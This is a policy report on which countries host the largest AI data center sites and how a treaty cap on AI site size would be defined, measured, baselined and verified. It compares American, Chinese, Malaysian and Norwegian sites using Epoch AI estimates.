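# Which countries host the largest AI sites, and what that means for a treaty cap on site size

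## What would a cap on the size of an AI site limit, and what is its baseline?

An AI site is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, that runs specialised AI chips with a common owner or operator. Companies often call it a campus. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The next four largest are also in the United States. Researchers who want governments to agree to restrain AI development have mostly proposed limits on computing power, because the most capable AI models need so much of it. One such limit is a facility cap, which is a treaty limit on the size of any single AI site. No facility cap is in force anywhere.

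This report follows the definition of a site used by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one site, whether or not they share a network. A rule of thumb like this is enough for a database, but a treaty would need a firmer definition, because a cap on each site would give companies a reason to split large sites into smaller ones.

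Something similar has happened in the Netherlands, where domestic planning law limits the size of data centers. Since 1 January 2024, Dutch rules have barred data centers of more than 10 hectares with a connected load of 70 MW, except in a few places, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*. Yet Microsoft will be the only tenant of a very large new data center in Amsterdam. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* reports that the application divided the project into three data centers with separate permits, none of which met the legal criteria for the ban.

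Several parties can have a stake in one site. Stargate Abilene is in Texas, so the United States is its host state. Oracle is the chip owner, the company that holds title to the chips. OpenAI is the user, the company that trains or runs its models there.

### Why size matters

Developers train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, by running a calculation on many thousands of chips at once. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout, which is easier when they are in one place. Larger single sites therefore help companies train more capable models, as Epoch AI notes in its record of the biggest ones. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the planned Stargate Abilene site will have more than 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It will need enough electricity to serve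 the population of Seattle.

Running a finished model also takes many chips, but the work is easier to split across sites than training is. A company can put copies of the model at several sites and send each user's request to one of them. A cap on site size would therefore probably restrict training more than everyday use.

Large sites are also hard to overlook. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, gives this as a reason for checking compliance with agreements through computing hardware, because large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. According to the brief, the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

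### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

IT power is the electrical capacity available to a site's computing hardware, in megawatts (MW). Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. IT power and total facility power both measure capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

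Megawatts do not measure a site's computing capacity, because some chips do more calculation per watt than others. H100-equivalents measure that capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, needed to supply it. One H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) per second, or FLOP/s, on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch believes most frontier training uses.

Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. From those two numbers:

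- 1,475,000 ÷ 1,246 gives about 1,180 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power.
- 1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives a peak speed of about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
- 1,246 × 1.4, the default factor, gives about 1,740 MW of total facility power.

The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt varies between sites. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 MW, or about 790 per megawatt, while Stargate Abilene has 1.019 million and 824 MW, or about 1,240 per megawatt. A cap of 1,000 MW would therefore cover New Carlisle but not Abilene, and a cap of one million H100-equivalents would cover Abilene but not New Carlisle. A treaty that capped "size" without naming a unit would leave unclear which of these sites it covered.

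Each unit has a practical drawback. Under a cap in megawatts, an owner could keep adding computing capacity by swapping in better chips. A cap in H100-equivalents would prevent this but is harder to check from outside. Epoch usually counts cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate IT power, then infers the chips from what the owner is known to have bought. Even the IT power estimate is rough, since Epoch expects it to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 1,000 MW could easily be above or below a 1,000 MW cap, so a treaty would need declarations and inspectors as well as satellites.

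### Other limits that sound similar

An early draft treaty to cap AI computing, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would ban the development of AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation to make. It would not restrict the size of a site, and states would only have to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made from 2023 onward and found that most also regulate models by training computation, with starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

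A facility cap limits how many operations a site can perform per second, while a training limit restricts the total number used in a training run. If the chips at Colossus 2 achieve 30 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable working assumption, the site would take about 13 days to complete 10²⁷ operations. A site one tenth the size would take about 132 days. A cap at that smaller size would therefore delay the run, but a training limit below 10²⁷ operations would forbid it no matter how long the developer was willing to wait.

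A developer could also split a training run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run powered from several locations. It could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days, a hundred times as many as were used to train Grok 4, the largest run at the time. Building and connecting the sites would be a real obstacle, but a facility cap alone would not prohibit such a run.

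*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) contains the published proposal closest to a cap on site size. In one of its options, regulators would limit either the speed of connections between chips or the maximum size of a cluster. A cluster is a set of chips wired together for joint work, so a very large site could comply by dividing its chips into separate clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also get around the limit by splitting a training run into smaller tasks that each comply.

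A limit on computing speed also comes close to a cap on site size. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that jurisdictions hosting AI systems cap the rate of computation behind a model's outputs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, alongside a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on total computation. For a model running steadily, the rate is approximately the speed of the cluster it runs on, according to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. By Epoch's formula, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, roughly one twenty-ninth of Colossus 2. But the limit applies to each AI system, so a site the size of Colossus 2 could host many systems that each stay below it.

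A national total would limit all the AI computing capacity in one country, however it was divided among sites. Under a cap of 1,000 MW per site, one site of 1,800 MW would break the limit but two separate sites of 900 MW would not, though the country has the same capacity either way. A country with fifty sites of 900 MW would also comply. National totals seem to have had little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements, and its tables include caps on chip production but no national total.

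Some draft agreements use the size of a chip collection to decide what inspectors should watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for instance, would allow more than 16 H100-equivalents together only in monitored facilities. A related text, *Article V Chip Consolidation* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would leave large data centers in place under supervision and move some smaller groups of chips into them. A facility cap would have nearly the opposite effect, encouraging companies to build more, smaller sites and giving inspectors more places to visit.

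How much this matters depends on the level of the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. Splitting a 1,200 MW site into four of 300 MW would leave four conspicuous sites. But a cap near 10 MW would push construction toward the sizes that satellites miss.

### The baseline

The baseline is the existing situation from which negotiators set a treaty's limits. For a cap on site size, they would have to agree on a maximum size, a reference date and a rule for sites that already exceed the maximum.

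The size is the threshold above which a site counts as large under the treaty, though a large site is not necessarily illegal. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, had a threshold of this sort. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the order required owners to report single data centers with fast internal networks and a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but owners could keep enlarging them. A facility cap makes the threshold a maximum, and a uniform ceiling applies the same maximum to every site in every country.

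The number of today's sites that a cap would affect depends heavily on where it is set. Only two known sites, both American, exceed 1,000 MW of IT power. A 10 MW cap would affect sites across the world. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, although it dates from 2023 and includes data centers that do no AI work.

The reference date is the day on which existing sites are measured to set the baseline. The date matters because the size of the largest site, as tracked by Epoch AI, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, and Colossus 2 now has more than seven times that. If negotiators capped sites at the size of the largest one existing on the reference date, and growth continued at this rate, moving the date a year later would more than triple the permitted size. Announcing the date in advance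 would encourage developers to rush to build larger sites before it. The biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a long negotiation would leave time to build one.

The treaty could require owners of existing sites above the cap to shrink them. Alternatively, it could exempt sites built before the reference date, letting them stay larger than new ones may be, which is often called grandfathering. An exemption is easier for whoever owns the big sites to accept, but it leaves the most powerful machines running. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, argues against proposals to ban new data centers in the United States on the grounds that existing data centers can run increasingly powerful models as algorithms become more efficient. The same argument applies to a treaty that restricts new sites and exempts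 old ones. Requiring existing sites to shrink would weaken the objection but not remove it, because better algorithms also increase what a site under the cap can do.

The treaty would also have to define "existing", since a site may be running, half built, or only permitted. The Netherlands faced this problem when its House of Representatives passed a motion to halt large-scale data center construction. Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* reports that the motion came too late for at least seven projects that already had permits and were under construction, while four more without permits awaited a minister's decision. In the Amsterdam case, the province also noted that the first plans dated from 2016, before the national ban. Every country with a half-finished site would have a reason to argue that the permit date should decide whether a site counts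 as existing.

An invented example shows how these choices decide which countries a cap affects. Country A has a site of 1,200 MW and no plans to enlarge it. Country B has a site of 300 MW that will reach 1,100 MW within a year. Country C has one of 150 MW that will grow to 400 MW. Let the cap be 1,000 MW, the reference date today, and existing sites exempt at their present size. Only B has to change its plans, by stopping 100 MW short. Now alter one choice at a time:

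- Lower the cap to 200 MW, and C has to change its plans as well.
- Move the reference date to a year from now, and B's finished site qualifies for the exemption, so the cap disturbs nobody's plans.
- Drop the exemption, and A has to switch off 200 MW.

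## Which countries host the largest AI sites today?

Each of the five largest known AI sites, all of them American, has a different chip owner. Epoch AI ranks them as follows, in figures from late November 2026:

| Site | State | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
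| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Together the five have about 4,400 MW of IT power, or 28 percent of the total at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch traces the record for computing capacity back to August 2024, when Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held it. Every later record holder that Epoch names is also American.

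The ranking changes within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, lists New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW. At about the same time, Epoch AI ranked DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site, fifth with 473 MW. In October, Prometheus was just below it at 471 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Prometheus then grew by about 200 MW, and Malaysia dropped out of the top five.

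Some of these jumps reflect revised estimates rather than new construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows Abilene rising from 421 MW to 618 MW on 28 October because Epoch revised its estimate, then to 824 MW on 1 November because more of the site had opened. A treaty that took its baseline from this list a week before 1 November would have recorded Abilene at about half its present size.

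### American sites and their owners

Abilene is one of several sites where one company owns the chips and another uses them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses capacity at the two largest sites but owns the chips at neither. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor, and SpaceXAI itself as users of that site. In May 2026 Anthropic also agreed to take all 340 MW of capacity at SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Meta, by contrast, both owns and uses the chips at Prometheus.

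Foreign companies will own some of the chips in the United States. Stargate, a $500 billion construction program by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has seven sites there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports, based on announcements from 2025, that SoftBank will own the hardware at two of them, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. Oracle will own the hardware at the other five, and all seven will serve OpenAI.

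Several sites under construction will be larger than any running now. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Stargate New Mexico should reach 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion 1,632 MW that year. New Carlisle should grow to 1,925 MW by then, and Colossus 2 to 1,531 MW in early 2027.

Dates like these tend to slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1,000 MW of total facility power, including cooling, in February 2026, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Based on Epoch's later figures and its usual factor of 1.4 for overheads, Colossus 2 passed that level around June and Abilene around the start of November. Prometheus still has no more than about 950 MW.

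Expansion plans can also pass from one company to another. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of total power, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe, which built the site, on 0.9 gigawatts next door. Neighboring facilities count as one site if they share a chip owner or an operator. Epoch found a similar mix of owners in Ohio, where Amazon and Microsoft sites share a business park with part of Prometheus. If a treaty defined sites by land instead of ownership, both places would have fewer, larger sites.

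Below the top five, the United States has many sites that would rank among the largest in any other country. Meta alone runs at least seven between 100 and 200 MW. Epoch AI's estimates put *Meta Temple* in Texas at 178 MW, *Meta Montgomery* in Alabama at 153, *Meta Cheyenne* in Wyoming at 152, *Meta Huntsville* in Alabama at 146, *Meta Eagle Mountain* in Utah at 133 and *Meta Aiken* in South Carolina at 129. The seventh, at Los Lunas in New Mexico, has 118 MW. Together the seven total about 1,000 MW and have more computing capacity than Abilene. A 200 MW cap would allow all of them at their present size, but Epoch expects Montgomery to reach 358 MW in early 2027.

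### How Epoch estimates a site's size

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse with cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Companies also tend to repeat their designs. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings they found to an Amazon site in Indiana.

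Cooling equipment is a guide to a site's power because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Researchers estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and the number and size of its fans, add up the units, and divide by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

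A count of the chips gives a better estimate, but companies rarely publish one. Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the server power each one needs, then by 1.14 to allow for the rest of the computing hardware. For the first part of Colossus 2, it used a SpaceX filing with US regulators that disclosed about 110,000 processors and 210 MW. Epoch took the 210 MW to be server power, and 210 × 1.14 gives the 239 MW of IT power in its record.

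Air-quality permits provide another check. Data centers normally need them because backup generators usually burn diesel, and the permits list the number and capacity of the generators. For Abilene, Epoch compared six sources, including cooling, chips and reported power. The estimates of each building's total power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

### How far to trust the estimates

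Epoch's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, puts Colossus 2 between 890 and 1,740 MW and New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 MW. The ranges overlap so much that New Carlisle could be the larger site. The filing makes the estimate for Colossus 2 more certain than most, but the order of the top five is still a best guess.

A few errors have been much bigger. When Epoch first analyzed Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are easy to underestimate because they can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

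Estimates of computing capacity are less certain than estimates of power, because Epoch usually has to infer which chips a site contains. On 6 November, Epoch lowered its estimate of the computing capacity of a Huawei site at Wuhu in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, almost entirely because it had revised its view of the mix of chips there. Its estimate of the site's power only fell from 199 to 197 MW.

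The database also leaves out much of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46 percent as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It mostly includes data centers that opened in 2024 or later. The minimum for inclusion is generally about 100 MW of IT power at full size, so many smaller sites are missing, and they could add up to a lot of computing.

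Coverage is also uneven between countries. The database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all American. Epoch has since added foreign sites and accepts smaller ones abroad than in the United States, which raises the foreign count. But permits are harder to find in many countries, and substations in China are often inside buildings, where they don't show up in satellite images. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from Epoch's September data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then covered were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

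### Which countries have sites above each size

The table below counts the sites that exceed each of four possible caps, according to Epoch's estimates. All the counts are minimums. The last column adds the sites under construction and the expanded existing sites that should exceed each cap by the end of 2028.

| IT power above | Operating now | Expected by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | United States 2 | United States 7 |
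| 500 MW | United States 5 | United States 12 |
| 200 MW | United States 8, Malaysia 1 | United States 17, China 2, Malaysia 1 |
| 100 MW | United States 15, China 3, Malaysia 1 | United States 22, China 3, Malaysia 1 |

Five American sites should join the two above 1,000 MW: Fairwater Wisconsin, Stargate New Mexico, Hyperion, Prometheus and the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas. Prometheus is only just above the line, at a projected 1,022 MW. Epoch gives the planned size of the Stargate sites in Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam County as total facility power. Dividing by 1.4 to convert to IT power puts all three above 500 MW. The Michigan site comes out right at 1,000 MW, so it is not counted as above that line. Several Stargate sites are due in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay of a few months could push them into 2029.

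The American sites counted at the 200 MW threshold are the top five, Colossus 1, a 210 MW site at Lake Mariner in New York, and Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma. Pryor's power is inferred from its 637,000 H100-equivalents. The two Chinese sites in the last column are both Huawei's. Epoch's log includes their planned size but no date, so counting them by 2028 is an assumption.

The table leaves out the Gulf, where the main project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. No Gulf site was among Epoch's five largest in early November, when the fifth-largest was 473 MW.

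Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the American lead at the top. Colossus 2 would have about 890 MW at the bottom of its range, still well above the roughly 660 MW that Malaysia's Nusajaya would have at the top of its range. A foreign site above 1,000 MW could in principle have gone unnoticed, but it would cost about $38 billion to build by Epoch's cost model and would need an enormous amount of cooling equipment. An unnoticed site would most likely be in China, because open sources reveal so little about sites there.

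The counts are less certain at lower size thresholds. Nusajaya's range extends past 500 MW, so the United States may not be the only country with a site that large. Wuhu, at 197 MW, could easily be above 200 MW already. The count of 15 American sites and three Chinese ones at the 100 MW threshold is a poor guide to the real ratio, because the database is missing so many sites in both countries. Adding up the sites in the database also wouldn't give each country's share of the world's AI computing, since the database probably covers less than half of it.

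Negotiators could say with some confidence that a cap of 1,000 MW per site would currently affect only sites in the United States. If the cap were 100 MW, they could not list the affected sites unless the host countries declared them.

### Hosts outside the United States, China and the Gulf

Malaysia hosts the largest site in this group by a wide margin. Developers moved to Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, after Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019. Existing data centers were using 7 percent of Singapore's electricity, according to Fortune (2025), and the city-state imports both power and water. Johor has cheap land and plentiful energy.

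Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the Nusajaya site has 473 MW of power and Nvidia chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s. Nearly half of that power depends on an assumed schedule for four unfinished buildings. In Epoch's latest satellite images, from spring 2026, those four looked almost finished, and six others with 240 MW were already running. Epoch allowed three months to complete the four and three more to bring them to full capacity, so it counted them as operational from 2 October. Even at 240 MW, Nusajaya would be larger than any Chinese site in the table.

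The operator's own figure is of similar size to Epoch's, but the two cover different capacity. DayOne's *OUR MARKETS* advertises 478 MW across Nusajaya and a second campus at Kempas, counting only capacity certified under LEED, a green-building scheme. Epoch's figure excludes Kempas and three older buildings at Nusajaya.

Epoch does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. The location reveals little about the owner, because companies from both of the leading AI powers operate in Johor. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* names ByteDance and Tencent from China, and Microsoft and Oracle from the United States. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia* reports that OpenAI also plans to use new data centers there through a company called Firmus, but these are not yet running. Malaysia therefore hosts a very large site but may have no say over what its chips compute, beyond what Malaysian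 law provides.

Norway has a smaller site close to opening. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* reported no buildings in operation in July 2026 and projected 92 MW by the end of the year. Nscale, a company that rents out AI computing, probably owns the chips, and Microsoft is probably the user. Because the chips will be so new, Epoch expects those 92 MW to supply 265,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as Colossus 1, one of the better-known American sites, gets from 340 MW. At 92 MW, the Norwegian site would be under a 100 MW cap.

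OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* presented the Narvik site as the company's first AI data center initiative in Europe. Construction went ahead, but ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that Microsoft will rent the capacity instead, and that more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips will go into the campus, which Nscale describes as 230 MW. The news came a week after OpenAI put its British Stargate project on hold, with nothing built there so far.

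In several other countries, the large AI sites are mostly still plans. In Australia, OpenAI and the data center company NEXTDC have a memorandum of understanding for a campus in Sydney, according to Structure Research, which tracks the industry. Such a memorandum usually doesn't commit either side to build anything.

Spencer Ogden's *How Is Asia Pacific Scaling Data Center Capacity Amid the AI Boom?* reports that South Korea plans to build 8,400 MW of data centers by 2029, with construction starting in the first half of 2028. The source is a recruitment firm, and the schedule looks optimistic. South Korea would have to build the equivalent of eight 1,000 MW sites at once, each at close to the fastest pace among the sites Epoch had tracked by late 2025. Those sites took between one year and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1,000 MW of total power.

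India has far more data center capacity planned than under construction. A joint venture of Reliance Industries, Brookfield and Digital Realty plans a gigawatt AI campus in Visakhapatnam. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* counts only 322 MW of data centers of all kinds under construction nationwide, against more than 8,000 MW committed or planned. If a treaty counted only sites where construction had begun, its baseline would exclude about 96 percent of India's pipeline.

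## How far behind the largest American sites are China's?

China's largest documented AI site has less than a fifth of the power of Colossus 2 and one twelfth of its computing capacity. The site, VNET Bayin, is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing. VNET, a Chinese data center company, probably doesn't own the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as their owner and user, but marks both entries as speculative.

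Epoch AI has published estimates for at least four Chinese sites above 100 MW:

| Site | Province or region | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Expected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin | Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 700 MW in late 2027 |
| Huawei Wuhu | Anhui | Huawei, mix uncertain | 197 MW | 53,000 | Above 200 MW, no date |
| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 351 MW in early 2028 |
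| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | No growth expected |

The earlier table of sites above each size omits VNET Bayin. With that site included, China has one site above 200 MW now and four above 100 MW. By the end of 2028 it should have one above 500 MW and three above 200 MW.

Four buildings at VNET Bayin have been running since December 2025. In Epoch's newest satellite image, from 6 May 2026, another building had all its cooling units and lacked only a roof, so the site may be larger by now. Epoch expects nine buildings to be running by late 2027 or early 2028, with 700 MW and 388,000 H100-equivalents. The site would then have slightly more power than Meta Prometheus has today, but half its computing capacity.

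Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, owns the chips at Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examined the campus building by building. It excluded one of the three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers for AI servers. Four buildings in the other zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. To judge which were running, Cottier and Bye looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored ghosting around the fans, which appears in satellite images when the blades are turning.

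Huawei's Horinger site has three buildings open. Epoch's record lists 170 MW, which is below their full capacity because only about 76 percent of server racks in the area are reportedly in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fourth building will open around 22 December 2026, bringing the site to 216 MW, and another in February 2028. One unconfirmed report mentions as many as 50 buildings eventually.

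The gap can also be measured in time. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. VNET Bayin passed 100,000 in December 2025, 15 months after the largest site did. As far as anyone can tell from outside, it has stayed at 123,000 since then, so it is now about two years behind. It would still be about two years behind if it reached 388,000 on schedule, because the record was 300,000 in June 2025 and, at its usual rate of growth, would have passed 388,000 around September 2025.

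### The gigawatt projects

News reports describe several Chinese projects of a gigawatt or more, which would have about as much power as the two largest American sites have now. There is no good evidence that any of them is running at close to that size.

The best-documented Chinese project belongs to the AI developer DeepSeek. iFeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek wants to add 1 GW of capacity in Ulanqab. DeepSeek would build some of it and rent the rest from other companies, and hopes to have at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Whether this capacity would count as one site under a treaty depends on how far apart the buildings are and who owns the chips in the rented ones. DeepSeek was already hiring data center staff for Ulanqab in April, according to Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026),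 and had probably been using other companies' buildings there.

The chips reported so far would use only part of a gigawatt. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes an initial plan for at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Each has about half the peak speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly what Horinger has today. The 160,000 chips would need less than 300 MW if each used as much power as Epoch's forecast implies for chips in Horinger's next building.

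Huawei may need more than a year to fill DeepSeek's planned order for AI chips, according to Сизов (2026), *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's story. DeepSeek currently plans to use the chips only to run models, not to train them.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is also building a 1 GW project and plans to use only Chinese chips, according to a 31 July iFeng article. iFeng also reported that a 1 GW data center would be far larger than any a Chinese company was then operating.

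A week later Envision, a Chinese green technology company, announced that its Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab had opened. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports the company's claim that no single AI data center in the world can produce more tokens, the small chunks of text that language models generate. The 2 GW figure given for the campus is its planned total. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs, studied the top contenders, and found only VNET Bayin and Huawei Wuhu likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Unless they missed Envision's campus, only a small fraction of the 2 GW is running.

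### Computing capacity per megawatt

VNET Bayin has about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power (123,000 ÷ 221), while Colossus 2 has about 1,180. The next table applies each site's ratio to two possible caps. Narvik is the Norwegian site due to open with Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

| A site built like | H100-equivalents per MW | Computing allowed by a 1,000 MW cap | Power needed for 1 million H100-equivalents |
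|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik (planned) | 2,880 | 2,880,000 | 350 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 1,180,000 | 840 MW |
| New Carlisle | 790 | 790,000 | 1,270 MW |
| VNET Bayin | 560 | 560,000 | 1,800 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 480 | 480,000 | 2,100 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | 270 | 270,000 | 3,700 MW |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 190 | 190,000 | 5,300 MW |

A limit in megawatts would therefore allow a site like VNET Bayin a little under half the computing capacity of one like Colossus 2. A limit in H100-equivalents would allow both the same capacity, but the Chinese site would need about twice the power.

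The difference in computing power per megawatt comes more from the chips than from the country. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, gets only about 40 percent more computing power per megawatt than VNET Bayin. Zhangbei has the worst ratio in the table even though Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that it runs on American chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and made it much slower at arithmetic to comply with US export rules.

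The gap per megawatt is also likely to grow. Narvik should get about five times as much computing from a megawatt as VNET Bayin does now. Epoch forecasts that Horinger will fall from 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt to 400 in 2028, because its next building adds 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. Under a cap in megawatts, even if no one added a building, American sites' advantage could grow from twofold when states signed the treaty to fivefold a few years later.

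A cap measured in H100-equivalents would be especially hard to check in China. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They had to infer the site's chips from Huawei's estimated sales and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use.

H100-equivalents also count only peak arithmetic speed, so they can understate some chips and overstate others. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Zhangbei may therefore be able to serve many more users than its 32,000 H100-equivalents suggest. The measure probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests by DeepSeek in which the Ascend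 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with the 76 percent implied by its specifications.

### Why cheap electricity does not close the gap

China has plenty of power for large sites. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) presents the country's huge electricity buildout as its edge over the United States. Ulanqab is particularly attractive because it is cold, windy and cheap. Huxiu puts the price of electricity there at about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.6 in eastern China.

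But electricity is a small part of a large site's cost. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) estimates that Ulanqab's electricity prices can save a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan a year, or about $700 million. Huxiu's prices imply a saving nearer 2.2 billion yuan. Either annual saving is less than 2 percent of the roughly $38 billion that such a site would cost under Epoch's model. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less expensive to run, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips.

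To match Colossus 2 with a site built like VNET Bayin, China would need about 2,650 MW of power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents of chips. That much power is a lot but not obviously out of reach, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce only 880,000 H100-equivalents in all of 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. At Huawei's 2026 rate, filling the site would take its entire output for 20 months. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei already cannot meet demand in China and has put off selling its AI chips worldwide.

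The shortage has two main causes, and US export controls make both worse. The first is less advanced manufacturing. The controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC can for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei's chips are also less energy-efficient as a result. According to Blablová and Rahman, the Ascend 910C performs 1,142 billion operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's B200 performs 2,250 billion. This difference accounts for most of the gap in computing power per megawatt between VNET Bayin and Colossus 2.

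Huawei's newer chips don't necessarily narrow the gap. A teardown found that the 910C contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei made the chip's processors smaller, probably so that fewer would be defective. As a result, the 950DT has a lower peak speed than the 910C at 8-bit precision, although its memory is faster.

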